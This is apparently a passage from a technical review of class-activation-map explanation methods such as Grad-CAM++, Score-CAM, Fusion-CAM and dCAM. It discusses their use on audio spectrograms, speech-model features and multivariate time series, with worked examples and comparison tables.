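*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses pictures that contain several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM may highlight only one. Its example uses three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern occupies 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 where the pattern is present and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller objects almost disappear. In a recording, a long siren could hide two short clicks in the same way. This can't happen with global average pooling, because the gradient there doesn't depend on how many cells are active.

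Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

α_k^c = Σ_t b_k^c(t) ReLU(g_k^c(t))

It then combines the feature maps as Grad-CAM does. The general formula for the coefficients b contains second and third derivatives. If the target is the exponential of the logit, and the layers after the feature maps are linear or use ReLU, it simplifies to

b_k^c(t) = 1 / (2 + S_k g_k^c(t)), where S_k = Σ_t A^k(t)

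with b set to zero where the gradient is zero. Grad-CAM++ therefore still needs only one backward pass. With activations of 1 in the three-map example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. The largest is now 1.8 times the smallest, instead of 7.5 times.

In practice the coefficients may have little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for 10,000 photographs on VGG-16 and found them nearly always close to 1/2, because S_k g was small compared with 2. Normalisation removes this constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM computed with only the positive gradients.

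They tested this by multiplying 4,219 photographs by their heatmaps and classifying the results. With heatmaps based on probabilities, the correct class's probability was on average 1.27 times as high for Grad-CAM++ as for Grad-CAM. Simply dropping negative gradients gave a ratio of 1.25, which supports their view that this step accounted for most of the improvement.

Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation. It uses a single equation per class to find many coefficients, so there are infinitely many solutions, and it treats the coefficients as constants even though they depend on the activations. They report a few enormous coefficients, the most extreme about −1.4 million, which occur when S_k g is close to −2. After an ordinary ReLU, S_k can't be negative, so S_k g can be close to −2 only if the gradient is negative, and the weight formula discards negative gradients. The instability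 therefore matters only in layers whose activations can be negative.

Dropping negative gradients prevents cancellation, but Grad-CAM++ still gives each feature map just one weight. The opening example shows the consequence when cell 2 is active as well:

| Method | A = (4, 0, 0, 0) | A = (4, 3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual contributions | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, −3, 0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
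| Grad-CAM++ | (0.67, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.33, 0, 0) |
| Layer-CAM | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| HiResCAM | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |

When cell 2 is active, Grad-CAM++ shows it at three-quarters of the maximum brightness, even though it counted against the class. Researchers use Grad-CAM++ on signals as well as photographs, for example in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023).

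### Score-CAM

Gradients vanish where a network's response is flat, which can leave a heatmap blank. Integrated Grad-CAM, one of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review, reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path of inputs. Score-CAM, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, uses no gradients at all. It stretches each feature map to the size of the input and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Then it multiplies the input by the result and runs the network again:

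α_k^c = f^c(X ∘ H_k) − f^c(X_b)

Here X is the input, H_k is the rescaled feature map, ∘ is elementwise multiplication, f^c is the network's output for class c, and X_b is a baseline input such as a black image. The heatmap is again the ReLU of the weighted sum of the feature maps.

This takes one forward pass for the feature maps, one for the baseline and one for each masked input, so a layer with 512 feature maps, as in Taylor and colleagues' detector, would need 514 passes.

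Wang and colleagues motivate their method with three feature maps whose Grad-CAM weights are 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When only the part of the picture that each map highlighted was kept, the map with the largest weight raised the class score least. This is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it may seem, because Grad-CAM multiplies each map's weight by its activations, so a map with a large weight can still contribute little to the heatmap.

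The Score-CAM paper also reports a lower average drop for its method. This is the average percentage fall in the class's probability when only the highlighted parts of a picture remain, with any rise counted as zero. On 2,000 photographs, it was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. But the test favours Score-CAM, which chooses its weights in much the same way, by masking the input and checking the class score.

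Score-CAM has other weaknesses:

- **Evidence that works only in combination.** If a detector responds only when a flat pitch and a click are both present, masks that keep one of them at a time barely raise the score. Both patterns then get low weights.
- **Evidence against the class.** The published algorithm passes the score differences through a softmax, which makes every weight positive. After an ordinary ReLU the activations can't be negative either, so nothing in the map can count against the class.
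- **Masks on spectrograms.** Multiplying by zero removes sound only if zero means silence. On a decibel scale where the loudest point is 0 and quiet points are at −80, it would turn silence into the loudest possible sound. The spectrogram needs rescaling first.

### Adding detail

**Averaging maps from several layers.** The speaker-recognition network in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* has four blocks of convolutional layers. For a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and 200 frames, the feature maps after the four blocks measure 80 × 200, 40 × 100, 20 × 50 and 10 × 25, so neighbouring cells in the last map are eight bands or eight frames apart.

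To add the finer detail of the earlier blocks, the software computes a map at each block, stretches all four to the spectrogram's size, rescales their values and averages them point by point. *Visualizing data augmentation in deep speaker recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with Layer-CAM, which the earlier paper had found the most reliable of three variants for speaker recognition.

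*Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* scales each map's values to between 0 and 1, then replaces each value x with tanh(5x), so 0.1 becomes 0.46 and 0.5 becomes 0.99. This makes weak evidence look much stronger and half the maximum hard to distinguish from the maximum. Averaging maps across layers also weights all layers equally, including early ones with noisy gradients. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) addresses this noise by replacing gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backward through the network according to fixed rules.

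**Guided Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues proposed this method along with Grad-CAM. It multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map by a second map that has a value for every point of the input:

G^c(x) = U(L^c)(x) × B^c(x)

U stretches the Grad-CAM map, and B^c comes from guided backpropagation, a backward pass to the input with an altered rule at each ReLU. According to Wikipedia, a gradient passes through only if both the ReLU's input and the gradient arriving from the layer above are positive. Computing both the map and B^c takes one forward and two backward passes.

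The extra detail in Guided Grad-CAM may have little to do with what the model learned. Draelos and Carin cite work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They also cite tests in which Guided Grad-CAM still gave convincing pictures after researchers randomised the network's weights. Plain Grad-CAM passed these tests. On a spectrogram, Guided Grad-CAM could trace harmonics and onsets sharply just because they are prominent in the sound.

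None of these methods can show which sensor mattered in a network with one-dimensional filters. dCAM, a method for time series, overcomes this limitation by rearranging the network's input.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combine Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. They remove the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values, then mask the picture with each map and use the resulting class scores to weight the two maps in a sum. Finally, they compare this sum with the Score-CAM map, after weighting both by their class scores. If the two values at a point are L1 and L2, the result is

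S × max(L1, L2) + (1 − S) × (L1 + L2)/2, where S = 1 − |L1 − L2|

The result is close to the larger value where the maps agree (0.8 and 0.6 give 0.78) and closer to the average where they disagree (0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58).

On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, the average drop was 13.25% for Fusion-CAM, 20.13% for Score-CAM and 26.32% for Grad-CAM. Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per picture, while Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds. Fusion-CAM's advantage was less clear in a deletion test, which removes the most highlighted points first and tracks the class's probability. Lower scores are better on this test, and Grad-CAM scored 18.23 to Fusion-CAM's 19.26.

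A standard ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's map before ReLU divides the logit exactly among the cells. Fusion-CAM is better than Grad-CAM at keeping the parts of an image that preserve the prediction, but its values don't represent contributions to the logit. Dekdegue and colleagues tested Fusion-CAM only on images, including photographs of diseased plants, so how well it works on audio and sensor data is unknown.

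A logit heatmap can change while every probability stays the same. To address this, *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) changes the final layers instead of the formula. It trains a copy of these layers to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and draws the heatmap from this copy.

With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, this reduced the average drop from 29.53% to 3.66% for car models and from 46.38% to 19.07% for bird species. Some other combinations got worse. With Layer-CAM on VGG-16, for example, the average drop for birds rose from 37.19% to 41.58%. These tests also used only images. A more basic concern is that the original layers still make the prediction, so the heatmap explains a different classifier that shares the same feature maps.

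Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues also review, explains the difference between the logits of the target class and a similar class, rather than the target logit alone. This extends the logit difference used for two-class detectors to problems with many classes. For a speaker classifier, it would show what distinguishes a speaker from the most similar-sounding alternative. The result depends on choosing a comparison class that the model could plausibly have confused with the target class.

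The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Source of weight | Separate weight per cell? | Passes needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | No | 1 forward, 1 backward | Opposite gradients cancel |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | No | 1 forward, 1 backward | Can highlight evidence against the class |
| Layer-CAM | Positive gradient | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Can highlight a cell that lowered the score overall |
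| HiResCAM | Signed gradient | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | No guarantee if several layers follow |
| Score-CAM | Class score for masked input | No | 1 forward per feature map, plus 2 | Slow; can miss evidence that works only in combination |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM map times guided backpropagation | Yes, per input point | 1 forward, 2 backward | Fine detail can survive randomised weights |
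| Fusion-CAM | Blend of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps | Blend varies by point | Score-CAM's, plus 3 forward and 1 backward | Slow; values are not contributions to the score |

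## Applying the method to spectrograms, waveforms and learned speech features

A Grad-CAM map has the same axes as the feature maps used to compute it, whichever variant sets the weights. These axes are always height and width for a photograph, but for a sound they depend on how the software represents the recording and on the directions in which the filters slide.

### What the axes mean

Two-dimensional filters keep both axes of a spectrogram, so a bright cell in the heatmap marks a range of frequencies during a stretch of time. One-dimensional filters keep only the time axis, so the heatmap is a curve over time. Raw waveforms and the output of speech models produce this kind of curve, as do spectrograms if the network treats the frequency bands as input channels.

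In *SignalGrad-CAM*, Pe, Buonocore and colleagues plotted a class activation curve over time for a one-dimensional network that labels everyday sounds. The curve for the label "keys jangling" was highest near the end of the recording, where the researchers heard the keys. The curve couldn't show whether the network had used the high ringing of the metal or the rhythm of the clinks.

| Input | Filters slide along | Axes of the map | What the map can't show |
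|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Time and frequency | Time and frequency | Which of two overlapping sounds mattered |
| Spectrogram, bands as channels | Time | Time | Which frequencies mattered |
| MFCCs | Time and coefficient | Time and coefficient | Which frequencies mattered |
| Waveform | Time | Time | Which frequencies mattered |
| Speech-model features | Time | Time | Which frequencies mattered, and exactly when the sound occurred |

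MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) are a compact summary of a spectrogram. Each coefficient describes the shape of a frame's whole spectrum, such as its overall tilt, so a bright heatmap cell at the fifth coefficient doesn't point to any particular frequency. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) note that explanations based on MFCCs are hard to connect with specific acoustic properties. They recommend keeping every dimension of the model's input in the explanation. They also advise computing importance for the smallest available units and only then grouping the values into speech sounds or words, because the models don't process speech in such units.

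### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Moving a sound pattern up or down a spectrogram can change what the sound is, whereas a cat is still a cat anywhere in a photograph. The hiss of an English "s" has most of its energy above about 4,000 Hz, and the same hiss at a lower frequency sounds more like "sh". In tonal languages, a change of pitch can turn one word into another.

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for all frequencies, so its heatmap can mislead when a network treats the same pattern differently at different frequencies. The ResNet34 speaker-recognition network in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* can do this because it pools its last feature maps over time but keeps their ten frequency rows separate. Suppose a filter is equally active in a low row and a high row, with gradients of 3 in the low row, −1 in the high row and 0 elsewhere. The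 average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM highlights both rows equally, even though activity in the high row lowers the speaker's score.

Simultaneous sounds also add together, whereas an object in a photograph usually hides whatever is behind it. A spectrogram cell may contain energy from a voice, its echo and a passing car, and the heatmap has only one value for all three. A much quieter sound can be almost invisible in the spectrogram. If one sound has a hundred times the energy of another, adding the quieter one typically raises the level by only 0.04 decibels.

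A single sound can occupy many separate frequency bands. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has energy near 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on, with 40 harmonics up to 8,000 Hz. Box-drawing tests on photographs rely on the evidence forming one connected region, so they are poorly suited to harmonics. Speaker identity is especially spread out. According to *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, it extends over nearly all frequency bands and stretches of time, which makes the important parts hard to locate.

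### How precisely a map can locate a sound

The same speaker network reduces 80 mel bands by 200 frames to 10 by 25 cells, so neighbouring cells are 8 bands or 8 frames apart. Frames are 10 milliseconds apart, which makes each time step 80 milliseconds. Words lasted 369 milliseconds on average, or between four and five steps, in the French recordings analysed in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023). Many single speech sounds would fit within one or two steps.

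Higher rows of cells in the map cover wider frequency ranges. If the 80 bands divide the mel scale evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz, the lowest row covers a range about 200 Hz wide and the highest a range about 1,900 Hz wide. For the voice with a pitch of 200 Hz, the top row combines nine or ten harmonics, so the map can't show which mattered.

The receptive field is much larger than the step. The table gives both for each of the network's four blocks, counting only convolutions and assuming that any downsampling in a block happens in its first convolution.

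| Block | Map size (bands × frames) | Time step | Receptive field in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 × 200 | 10 ms | 15 |
| 2 | 40 × 100 | 20 ms | 45 |
| 3 | 20 × 50 | 40 ms | 137 |
| 4 | 10 × 25 | 80 ms | 225 |

A cell in the middle of the last map can therefore depend on the entire spectrogram. The network also has squeeze-and-excitation layers, which rescale each feature map using the averages of all the maps. These layers make even a cell in the first block depend on the whole recording.

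Readings near the centre of a receptive field have more influence than those at the edges. In a stack of two three-wide filters, the central reading reaches the final cell by three routes and the outermost readings by one each. Further layers make the centre more dominant. If all the filter weights in the speaker network were equal, and there were no other connections between layers, about 95% of the influence on a last-block cell would come from within 38 frames of its centre, which is almost 0.4 seconds, or nearly five cells, on either side. Trained weights would give a different figure, but an 80-millisecond cell clearly reflects more than 80 milliseconds of sound.

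Upsampling the map to the size of the spectrogram smooths it without adding information. With bilinear interpolation, a single bright cell becomes a ramp that rises for 80 milliseconds and falls for 80 milliseconds, even if the cause was a 5-millisecond click. In *CRITS*, Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe this blurring as a weakness of Grad-CAM and say that upsampling can also add artefacts. They instead use a time-series classifier with only one convolutional layer, which lets them trace the exact weight of each input value.

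Stretching the map can also shift it. If each halving uses a three-frame filter with one frame of padding on each side, the cells in the last map are centred on frames 1, 9, 17 and so on. A common resizing rule places them at the middle of eight-frame blocks, at 4.5, 12.5 and 20.5. The heatmap then lags behind the sound by 3.5 frames, or 35 milliseconds, which is enough to move a peak from one speech sound to the next.

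Padding, the zeros that a network assumes beyond the edges of the input, can create false patterns there. For example, the peak filter with weights −1, 2, −1 outputs zero inside a steady signal of 1, 1, 1, 1. At each end, one neighbour is a padded zero, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1, as if there were a small peak. On a spectrogram, the same can happen at the highest and lowest frequencies. One way to check a bright stripe at the edge of a heatmap is to cut the recording at a slightly different point. If the stripe stays at the edge while the sound moves, padding is the likely cause.

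Software may also pad whole recordings to a standard length. Whisper pads every input with silence to 30 seconds, so a two-second recording fills only the first 100 of its 1,500 frames, and the rest of the map has to be cut off. Taylor and colleagues leave padded frames out of the average in their detector, so those frames can't affect the score directly.

### Which layer to use

Deep layers usually give coarse maps that depend on the class, while shallow layers give detailed maps that look more like the input. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a different ResNet34 speaker network. They joined one second of speaker A to one second of speaker B, then computed a Grad-CAM map for each speaker. A class-discriminative map should highlight the left half for speaker A and the right half for speaker B.

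| Layer used for Grad-CAM | Share of map on the left, explaining A | Share of map on the left, explaining B |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 50% | 53% |
| Last block | 76% | 20% |

The first-block map barely changed, while the last-block map moved to the correct speaker. The first-block map had thin curves that resembled formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, while the last-block map had only large blobs. A viewer could easily prefer the first-block map because it looks like speech, although it showed almost nothing about which speaker the network had recognised. The comparison used a single pair of recordings, and the layers rank differently on the masking scores in the same paper.

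The large cells of a coarse map can cover silence next to the relevant sound, so an intermediate layer may be a reasonable compromise. In the network from the resolution table, the second block has a time step of 20 milliseconds and a receptive field of 45 frames. Before relying on the finer map, users can check it by drawing it for at least two classes. If it hardly changes between classes, it probably shows where there is sound rather than what supported the decision.

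### Features from pretrained speech models

Many recent speech classifiers start with a self-supervised model such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM, trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The transformer in wav2vec 2.0 lets the output for each 20-millisecond frame draw on the entire recording (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020).

Some mixing occurs even before the first transformer layer, because wav2vec 2.0 encodes the order of the frames by adding the output of a wide convolution to each frame's feature vector. This gives every vector 1.25 seconds of context on each side, according to *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024).

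Grad-CAM is often applied to a convolutional layer above the transformer, as in Taylor and colleagues' WavLM-based detector. The resulting map can mislead because the transformer's attention layers move information between frames. Suppose a click in frame 1 gives three frames the values 5, 0 and 0, and a simplified attention layer adds to each frame a weighted average of all three. For frames 1 and 2, all the weight is on frame 2, whose value is 0, so they stay the same. For frame 3, the weights are 0.8 on frame 1 and 0.2 on itself, so its new value is 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, although the click was in frame 1.

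| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Heatmap, if the classifier averages the frames | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The heatmap correctly shows that the classifier used the vector at frame 3. But there was no sound at frame 3, and changing the click in frame 1 would change both bright values. In general, if h(t) is the transformer's output at frame t and x(τ) is the sound at time τ, the effect of a small change in the sound is

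∂y^c/∂x(τ) = Σ_t ∂y^c/∂h(t) × ∂h(t)/∂x(τ)

A heatmap computed from the transformer's outputs is based on how the score depends on h(t). It leaves out the last factor, which describes how each output depends on sound from other times. A frame can therefore matter to the score even when the sound at that time does not.

Mohebbi and colleagues found such mixing in a wav2vec 2.0-type model trained to transcribe French. The words *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, so a speech recogniser has to use another word, such as *le* or *les*, to choose the spelling. The researchers removed the information coming from the earlier word and measured how much the vectors for the later word changed. The earlier word contributed prominently in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. A heatmap could therefore highlight *livres* because of evidence in *les*. Whisper's encoder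 did little of this mixing and left most of the task to the decoder, which writes the text.

In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) studied how far information usually travels between frames. They cut away the sound around a frame, checked how much HuBERT's output for that frame changed, and concluded that the model effectively uses about 2 seconds on either side. They also measured how strongly each output responds to small changes in the transformer's input at different frames. In HuBERT, this influence peaked sharply at the frame itself and fell quickly on both sides. In wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, mixing across frames increased up to about the seventh of 12 layers and then levelled off.

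These results suggest that a broad bright stretch is often roughly in the right place, but a single bright 20-millisecond frame is weak evidence about the sound at that instant. Even the rough location isn't guaranteed, because the measurements average over many frames and could miss an occasional long-distance link like the one between *les* and *livres*. In a two-second recording, a context of 2 seconds on either side also covers the whole recording. Training the speech model further for a new task could change how it mixes information. Taylor and colleagues kept WavLM fixed, so the measurements of pretrained models are more relevant to their detector than to one that retrains WavLM.

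The same difficulty affects other explanation methods that stop at these features. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an average genuine-speech vector to the actual features. They summed the results within each WavLM frame and treated the frames as times in the recording. In one follow-up test, they altered the feature vectors of silent frames, which shifted the scores of two of their three detectors strongly towards "genuine" but barely affected the third. The first two detectors therefore used those vectors, but the vectors may also have carried information about nearby speech. Altering the silence in the recording and running WavLM again would test the effect of the sound directly.

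### Using Grad-CAM below or inside the transformer

Computing the map before the transformer avoids the mixing. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, used the last layer of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional encoder, where each cell depends on only 25 milliseconds of sound. The timing is then clear, but the weights are less reliable. The gradients pass back through the whole transformer, so they can vary widely between frames, and Grad-CAM averages them into one weight per feature map.

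Grinberg and colleagues compared this with their own method, GATR, which follows relevance through the attention layers. GATR multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive values and combines them layer by layer. In the three-frame example, it would assign all the relevance to frame 1. When they multiplied recordings from a standard test set by each method's heatmap, the detector's confidence dropped by an average of 0.35% for GATR and 5.68% for Grad-CAM. This measure favours broad maps, since a map close to 1 everywhere leaves the recording almost unchanged. GATR also did better on most of the other tests. On a second set of more realistic recordings, however, adding noise to the most highlighted parts caused more errors with Grad-CAM's map than with GATR's, which suggests that Grad-CAM's map had highlighted more important parts.

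Grad-CAM can also run on a transformer layer. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every position, and the kth number across all positions can serve as feature map k. The formula stays the same, but its assumptions fit less well. The positions have already exchanged information, and the activations can be negative, so a feature map with a positive weight can also subtract support. Some transformers classify from one special position. The gradient is then zero at every other position in the final layer's output, so the user has to choose an earlier point in the network.

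An audio spectrogram transformer divides a spectrogram into small patches and treats each one as a position, so the heatmap covers both time and frequency. In *XSQ-AST*, Heritage, Resti and colleagues (2026) adapted Grad-CAM to the last layer of such a model. The model rates the quality of synthetic speech from 1 to 5 instead of choosing a class, so they used the heatmap to explain the rating. They assumed that the model starts from a perfect score and subtracts points for faults.

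Forty listeners marked the faulty parts of 30 recordings. The researchers compared these marks with each map's values over time. The median rank correlation was 0.40 for the positive version of Grad-CAM, −0.02 for raw attention weights, and 0.44 for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers without using gradients. Grad-CAM did best for overall quality (0.65) but poorly for colouration, a distortion of the sound's timbre (0.09).

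The comparison shows that Grad-CAM on a transformer layer can find faults that people hear. It doesn't show that the model based its rating on those faults, because the researchers didn't remove the highlighted parts and have the model rate the speech again. They also chose recordings with localised faults and relatively concentrated maps, which may have made agreement more likely. The listeners marked only times, so the comparison didn't test whether the maps highlight the right frequencies.

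## Applying the method to time series

### One value per time step

A heatmap over a time series is easiest to read when the network never shortens the series. The three-layer network that Wang and colleagues built in 2016 keeps the full length because its filters, which are 8, 5 and 3 time steps wide, move one step at a time, and there is no pooling between layers. Its heatmap therefore does not need to be stretched to match the input, which avoids the blurring and time shifts that can occur on spectrograms.

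Wang and colleagues illustrated the method on CBF (cylinder-bell-funnel), a benchmark of artificial series in three classes, each with its own shape. The network classified every test series correctly. For one class, the map was brightest where the series drops sharply. For another, it followed a sharp rise and the smooth decline after it, and for the third it covered a long plateau in the middle.

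A person would probably point to the same places. The map shows that the evidence for the first class is near the drop, but not what distinguishes this drop from the one after a plateau. Since a plateau also ends in a sharp drop, a drop alone can't identify the first class. The network probably also uses the readings just before the drop, which fall within the 14-step receptive field of the bright cells.

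The maps were less clear on StarLightCurves, a dataset of stars' brightness over time in which two classes have similar shapes. The map for one of these classes was almost uniform, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the signal's smoothness.

### Gravitational-wave signals

*Deep Learning for Detecting Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescences* (Sasaoka, Hou and colleagues, 2023) applied Grad-CAM to a one-dimensional network that classifies four seconds of data from three detectors. The classes are noise and three kinds of merger: two black holes, a neutron star and a black hole, or two neutron stars. Lighter pairs produce longer signals, so two neutron stars produce the longest. The researchers added simulated signals to real detector noise, and the network was right more than 90% of the time when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 13.

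Where the heatmap was brightest depended on the length of the signal. For two black holes, it was brightest around the merger. For a neutron star and a black hole, it peaked before the merger. For two neutron stars, the values were lower and had several peaks, the highest of which came earlier still. This shift is physically plausible because a longer signal contains more evidence from before the merger. For noise, the heatmap was almost flat.

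The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers plotted only one recording per class. They also placed every merger in the last 0.1 seconds of the four-second window, so a bright stretch near the merger is also near the edge, where padding can create false patterns. Moving the merger to the middle of the window and redrawing the heatmap would show whether the bright stretch follows the merger or stays at the edge.

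The network combines all three detectors in its first layer, so the heatmap also can't show which detector supplied the evidence.

### Why the curve can't name the sensor

The review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) explains that one-dimensional filters add up the readings from every sensor, and that CAM gives only a single curve over time. If a filter weights two sensors equally, readings of 3 and 0 have the same effect on later layers as readings of 0 and 3.

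*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) applies CAM to badminton strokes recorded as six series of motion readings. For both a smash and a clear (a high shot to the back of the court), CAM highlighted one stretch of time across all six series, so it couldn't show which aspect of the movement distinguished the two strokes.

One simple remedy is to slide each filter along one sensor at a time, so every sensor keeps its own row in the feature maps. But then no filter combines data from two sensors, and the network can't learn a class that depends on, say, two sensors peaking at the same moment. On 23 benchmark datasets, this change lowered the average accuracy of a standard convolutional network from 75.8% to 70.1%.

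### Finding the sensor by rearranging the input

dCAM keeps filters that span all the sensors, and identifies the important ones by changing their order. With D sensors, it works as follows:

1. **Build the input.** The software stacks D copies of the recording as rows, each with the sensors in a different order. It shifts the order by one place per row, so each sensor occupies every position exactly once.
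2. **Train the network.** A two-dimensional network processes each row separately, with filters that span all D positions. It ends in global average pooling, so CAM gives one curve per row. Each curve belongs to an ordering of the sensors, not to a single sensor.
3. **Shuffle the sensors.** The software puts the sensors in a random order, rebuilds the input and computes the curves again without retraining. Boniol and colleagues used 100 random orders.
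4. **Sort the curves.** For each sensor and position, it averages the curves from all the rows in which that sensor held that position.
5. **Extract the map.** It measures how much the averages for each sensor vary between positions.

The final value for sensor d at time t is

dCAM(d, t) = Var_p[ M(d, p, t) ] × μ(t)

Here M(d, p, t) is the average from step 4 for sensor d in position p, and the variance is taken over positions. The factor μ(t) is proportional to the average over all sensors and positions, so moments with little evidence for the class stay dark.

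The method works because the filter weights are tied to positions. Moving an important sensor changes a row's curve, while swapping two irrelevant sensors doesn't. For example, suppose only sensor B matters out of three sensors, and at some moment a row's value is 5 when B is in position 1, 1 when B is in position 2, and 0 when B is in position 3.

| Sensor | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean | Variance |
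|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.17 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.67 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.17 |

The means are all equal, so we can't identify B from them, but B's variance is four times that of A or C. A and C vary only because they can't share a position with B. When A is in position 1, for example, B must be in position 2 or 3, which gives an average of 0.5. With ten sensors, this unwanted variance would be 1/81 of B's.

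dCAM uses a variance, which has no direction, so it doesn't show whether a sensor's readings counted for or against the class. Unlike CAM's values, dCAM's values also don't add up to the logit.

### How well dCAM finds planted patterns

Boniol and colleagues tested dCAM on series in which they planted patterns at known places. In the first type of dataset, one class contains patterns on two sensors that the other class lacks. In the second type, both classes contain patterns and differ only in when the patterns occur. In one class, the patterns on two sensors occur at the same time.

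The map score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every planted point ranks above all other points, and about 0.02 for a random map. The results are for ten-sensor series built from StarLightCurves. MTEX-CNN is an earlier network that processes each sensor separately before combining them.

| Network and map | Accuracy, patterns present or absent | Map score | Accuracy, patterns coincide or not | Map score |
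|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with CAM | 95% | 0.07 | 71% | 0.026 |
| ResNet with one-sensor filters and CAM | 100% | 0.92 | 53% | 0.025 |
| MTEX-CNN with Grad-CAM | 99% | 0.40 | 58% | 0.15 |
| ResNet with rearranged input and dCAM | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.43 |

The network with one-sensor filters gave by far the best map when each sensor could be judged separately. When the class depended on timing between sensors, it classified at close to chance and its map was no better than random. Only dCAM did reasonably well on both types of problem. Plain CAM was bound to score badly because it produces a single curve, which the researchers had to copy to all ten sensors.

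Scores of about 0.4 mean the ranking still contains many errors. Some of these errors may come from the scoring, which counts every point of a planted pattern as important even if the classifier needs only part of it. dCAM also depends on an accurate classifier. On the timing task with 100 sensors, accuracy fell to 56% and the map score to 0.004.

On real data, where the correct map is unknown, Boniol and colleagues suggest checking what share of the shuffled inputs the network still classifies correctly. A low share usually means the map is poor, though a map can also be poor when the share is high.

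With dCAM, each filter requires D times as much computation as in an ordinary network, and one explanation takes 100 forward passes instead of one. Training still took about as long overall, because the network needed fewer passes through the data. The network must be trained on the rearranged input from the start, so dCAM can't explain an existing classifier of another design.

The researchers also applied dCAM to 39 recordings of surgeons stitching with a robot, each with 76 series of sensor readings. An earlier study had used CAM to find that pulling the suture with the left hand was typical of novices. dCAM highlighted the same gesture and also showed that the left gripper's angle was the most active sensor reading during it. This extra detail would be more useful to a trainer, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the gripper readings would change the label.

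### A network with two branches

Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *XCM*, took a cheaper approach. They designed a network for which ordinary Grad-CAM can show both the time and the sensor. It processes the input in two parallel branches:

- **The two-dimensional branch** has filters that each cover several time steps of one sensor. Its feature maps have a row for every sensor.
- **The one-dimensional branch** has filters that cover all the sensors at once. Its feature maps have only a time axis.

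Each branch merges its feature maps into one. The network then joins the two results, applies another one-dimensional convolution and ends in global average pooling. Padding keeps the feature maps the same length as the input series. Grad-CAM gives a heatmap over sensors and time when applied to the first layer of the two-dimensional branch, and a curve over time when applied to the first layer of the one-dimensional branch. Computing either one takes one forward and one backward pass.

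Fauvel and colleagues tested the maps on 20 artificial series with two sensors and 100 time steps. All were sine waves, but in one class the first sensor had a square pulse from step 60 to step 80. XCM and MTEX-CNN both classified all ten test series correctly. The researchers then kept the parts of each map above 0.6 and measured their overlap with the pulse, dividing the number of steps in both by the number in at least one of them.

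In the plotted series, XCM's map highlighted steps 63 to 76, an overlap of 0.65. MTEX-CNN's maps had an overlap of about 0.4. The highlighted region started too late in its time map and ran from step 34 to step 83 in its sensor map. MTEX-CNN shortens the series, so its maps have to be stretched back to the original length. The comparison depends on the threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher one could have made MTEX-CNN's maps more precise.

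XCM's sensor map also had bright patches on the second sensor, whose sine wave was the same in both classes. Fauvel and colleagues consider these patches irrelevant because they recur regularly. Grad-CAM's averaging may have caused the patches, since it gives each feature map one weight, while the later convolution in XCM has separate weights for each sensor.

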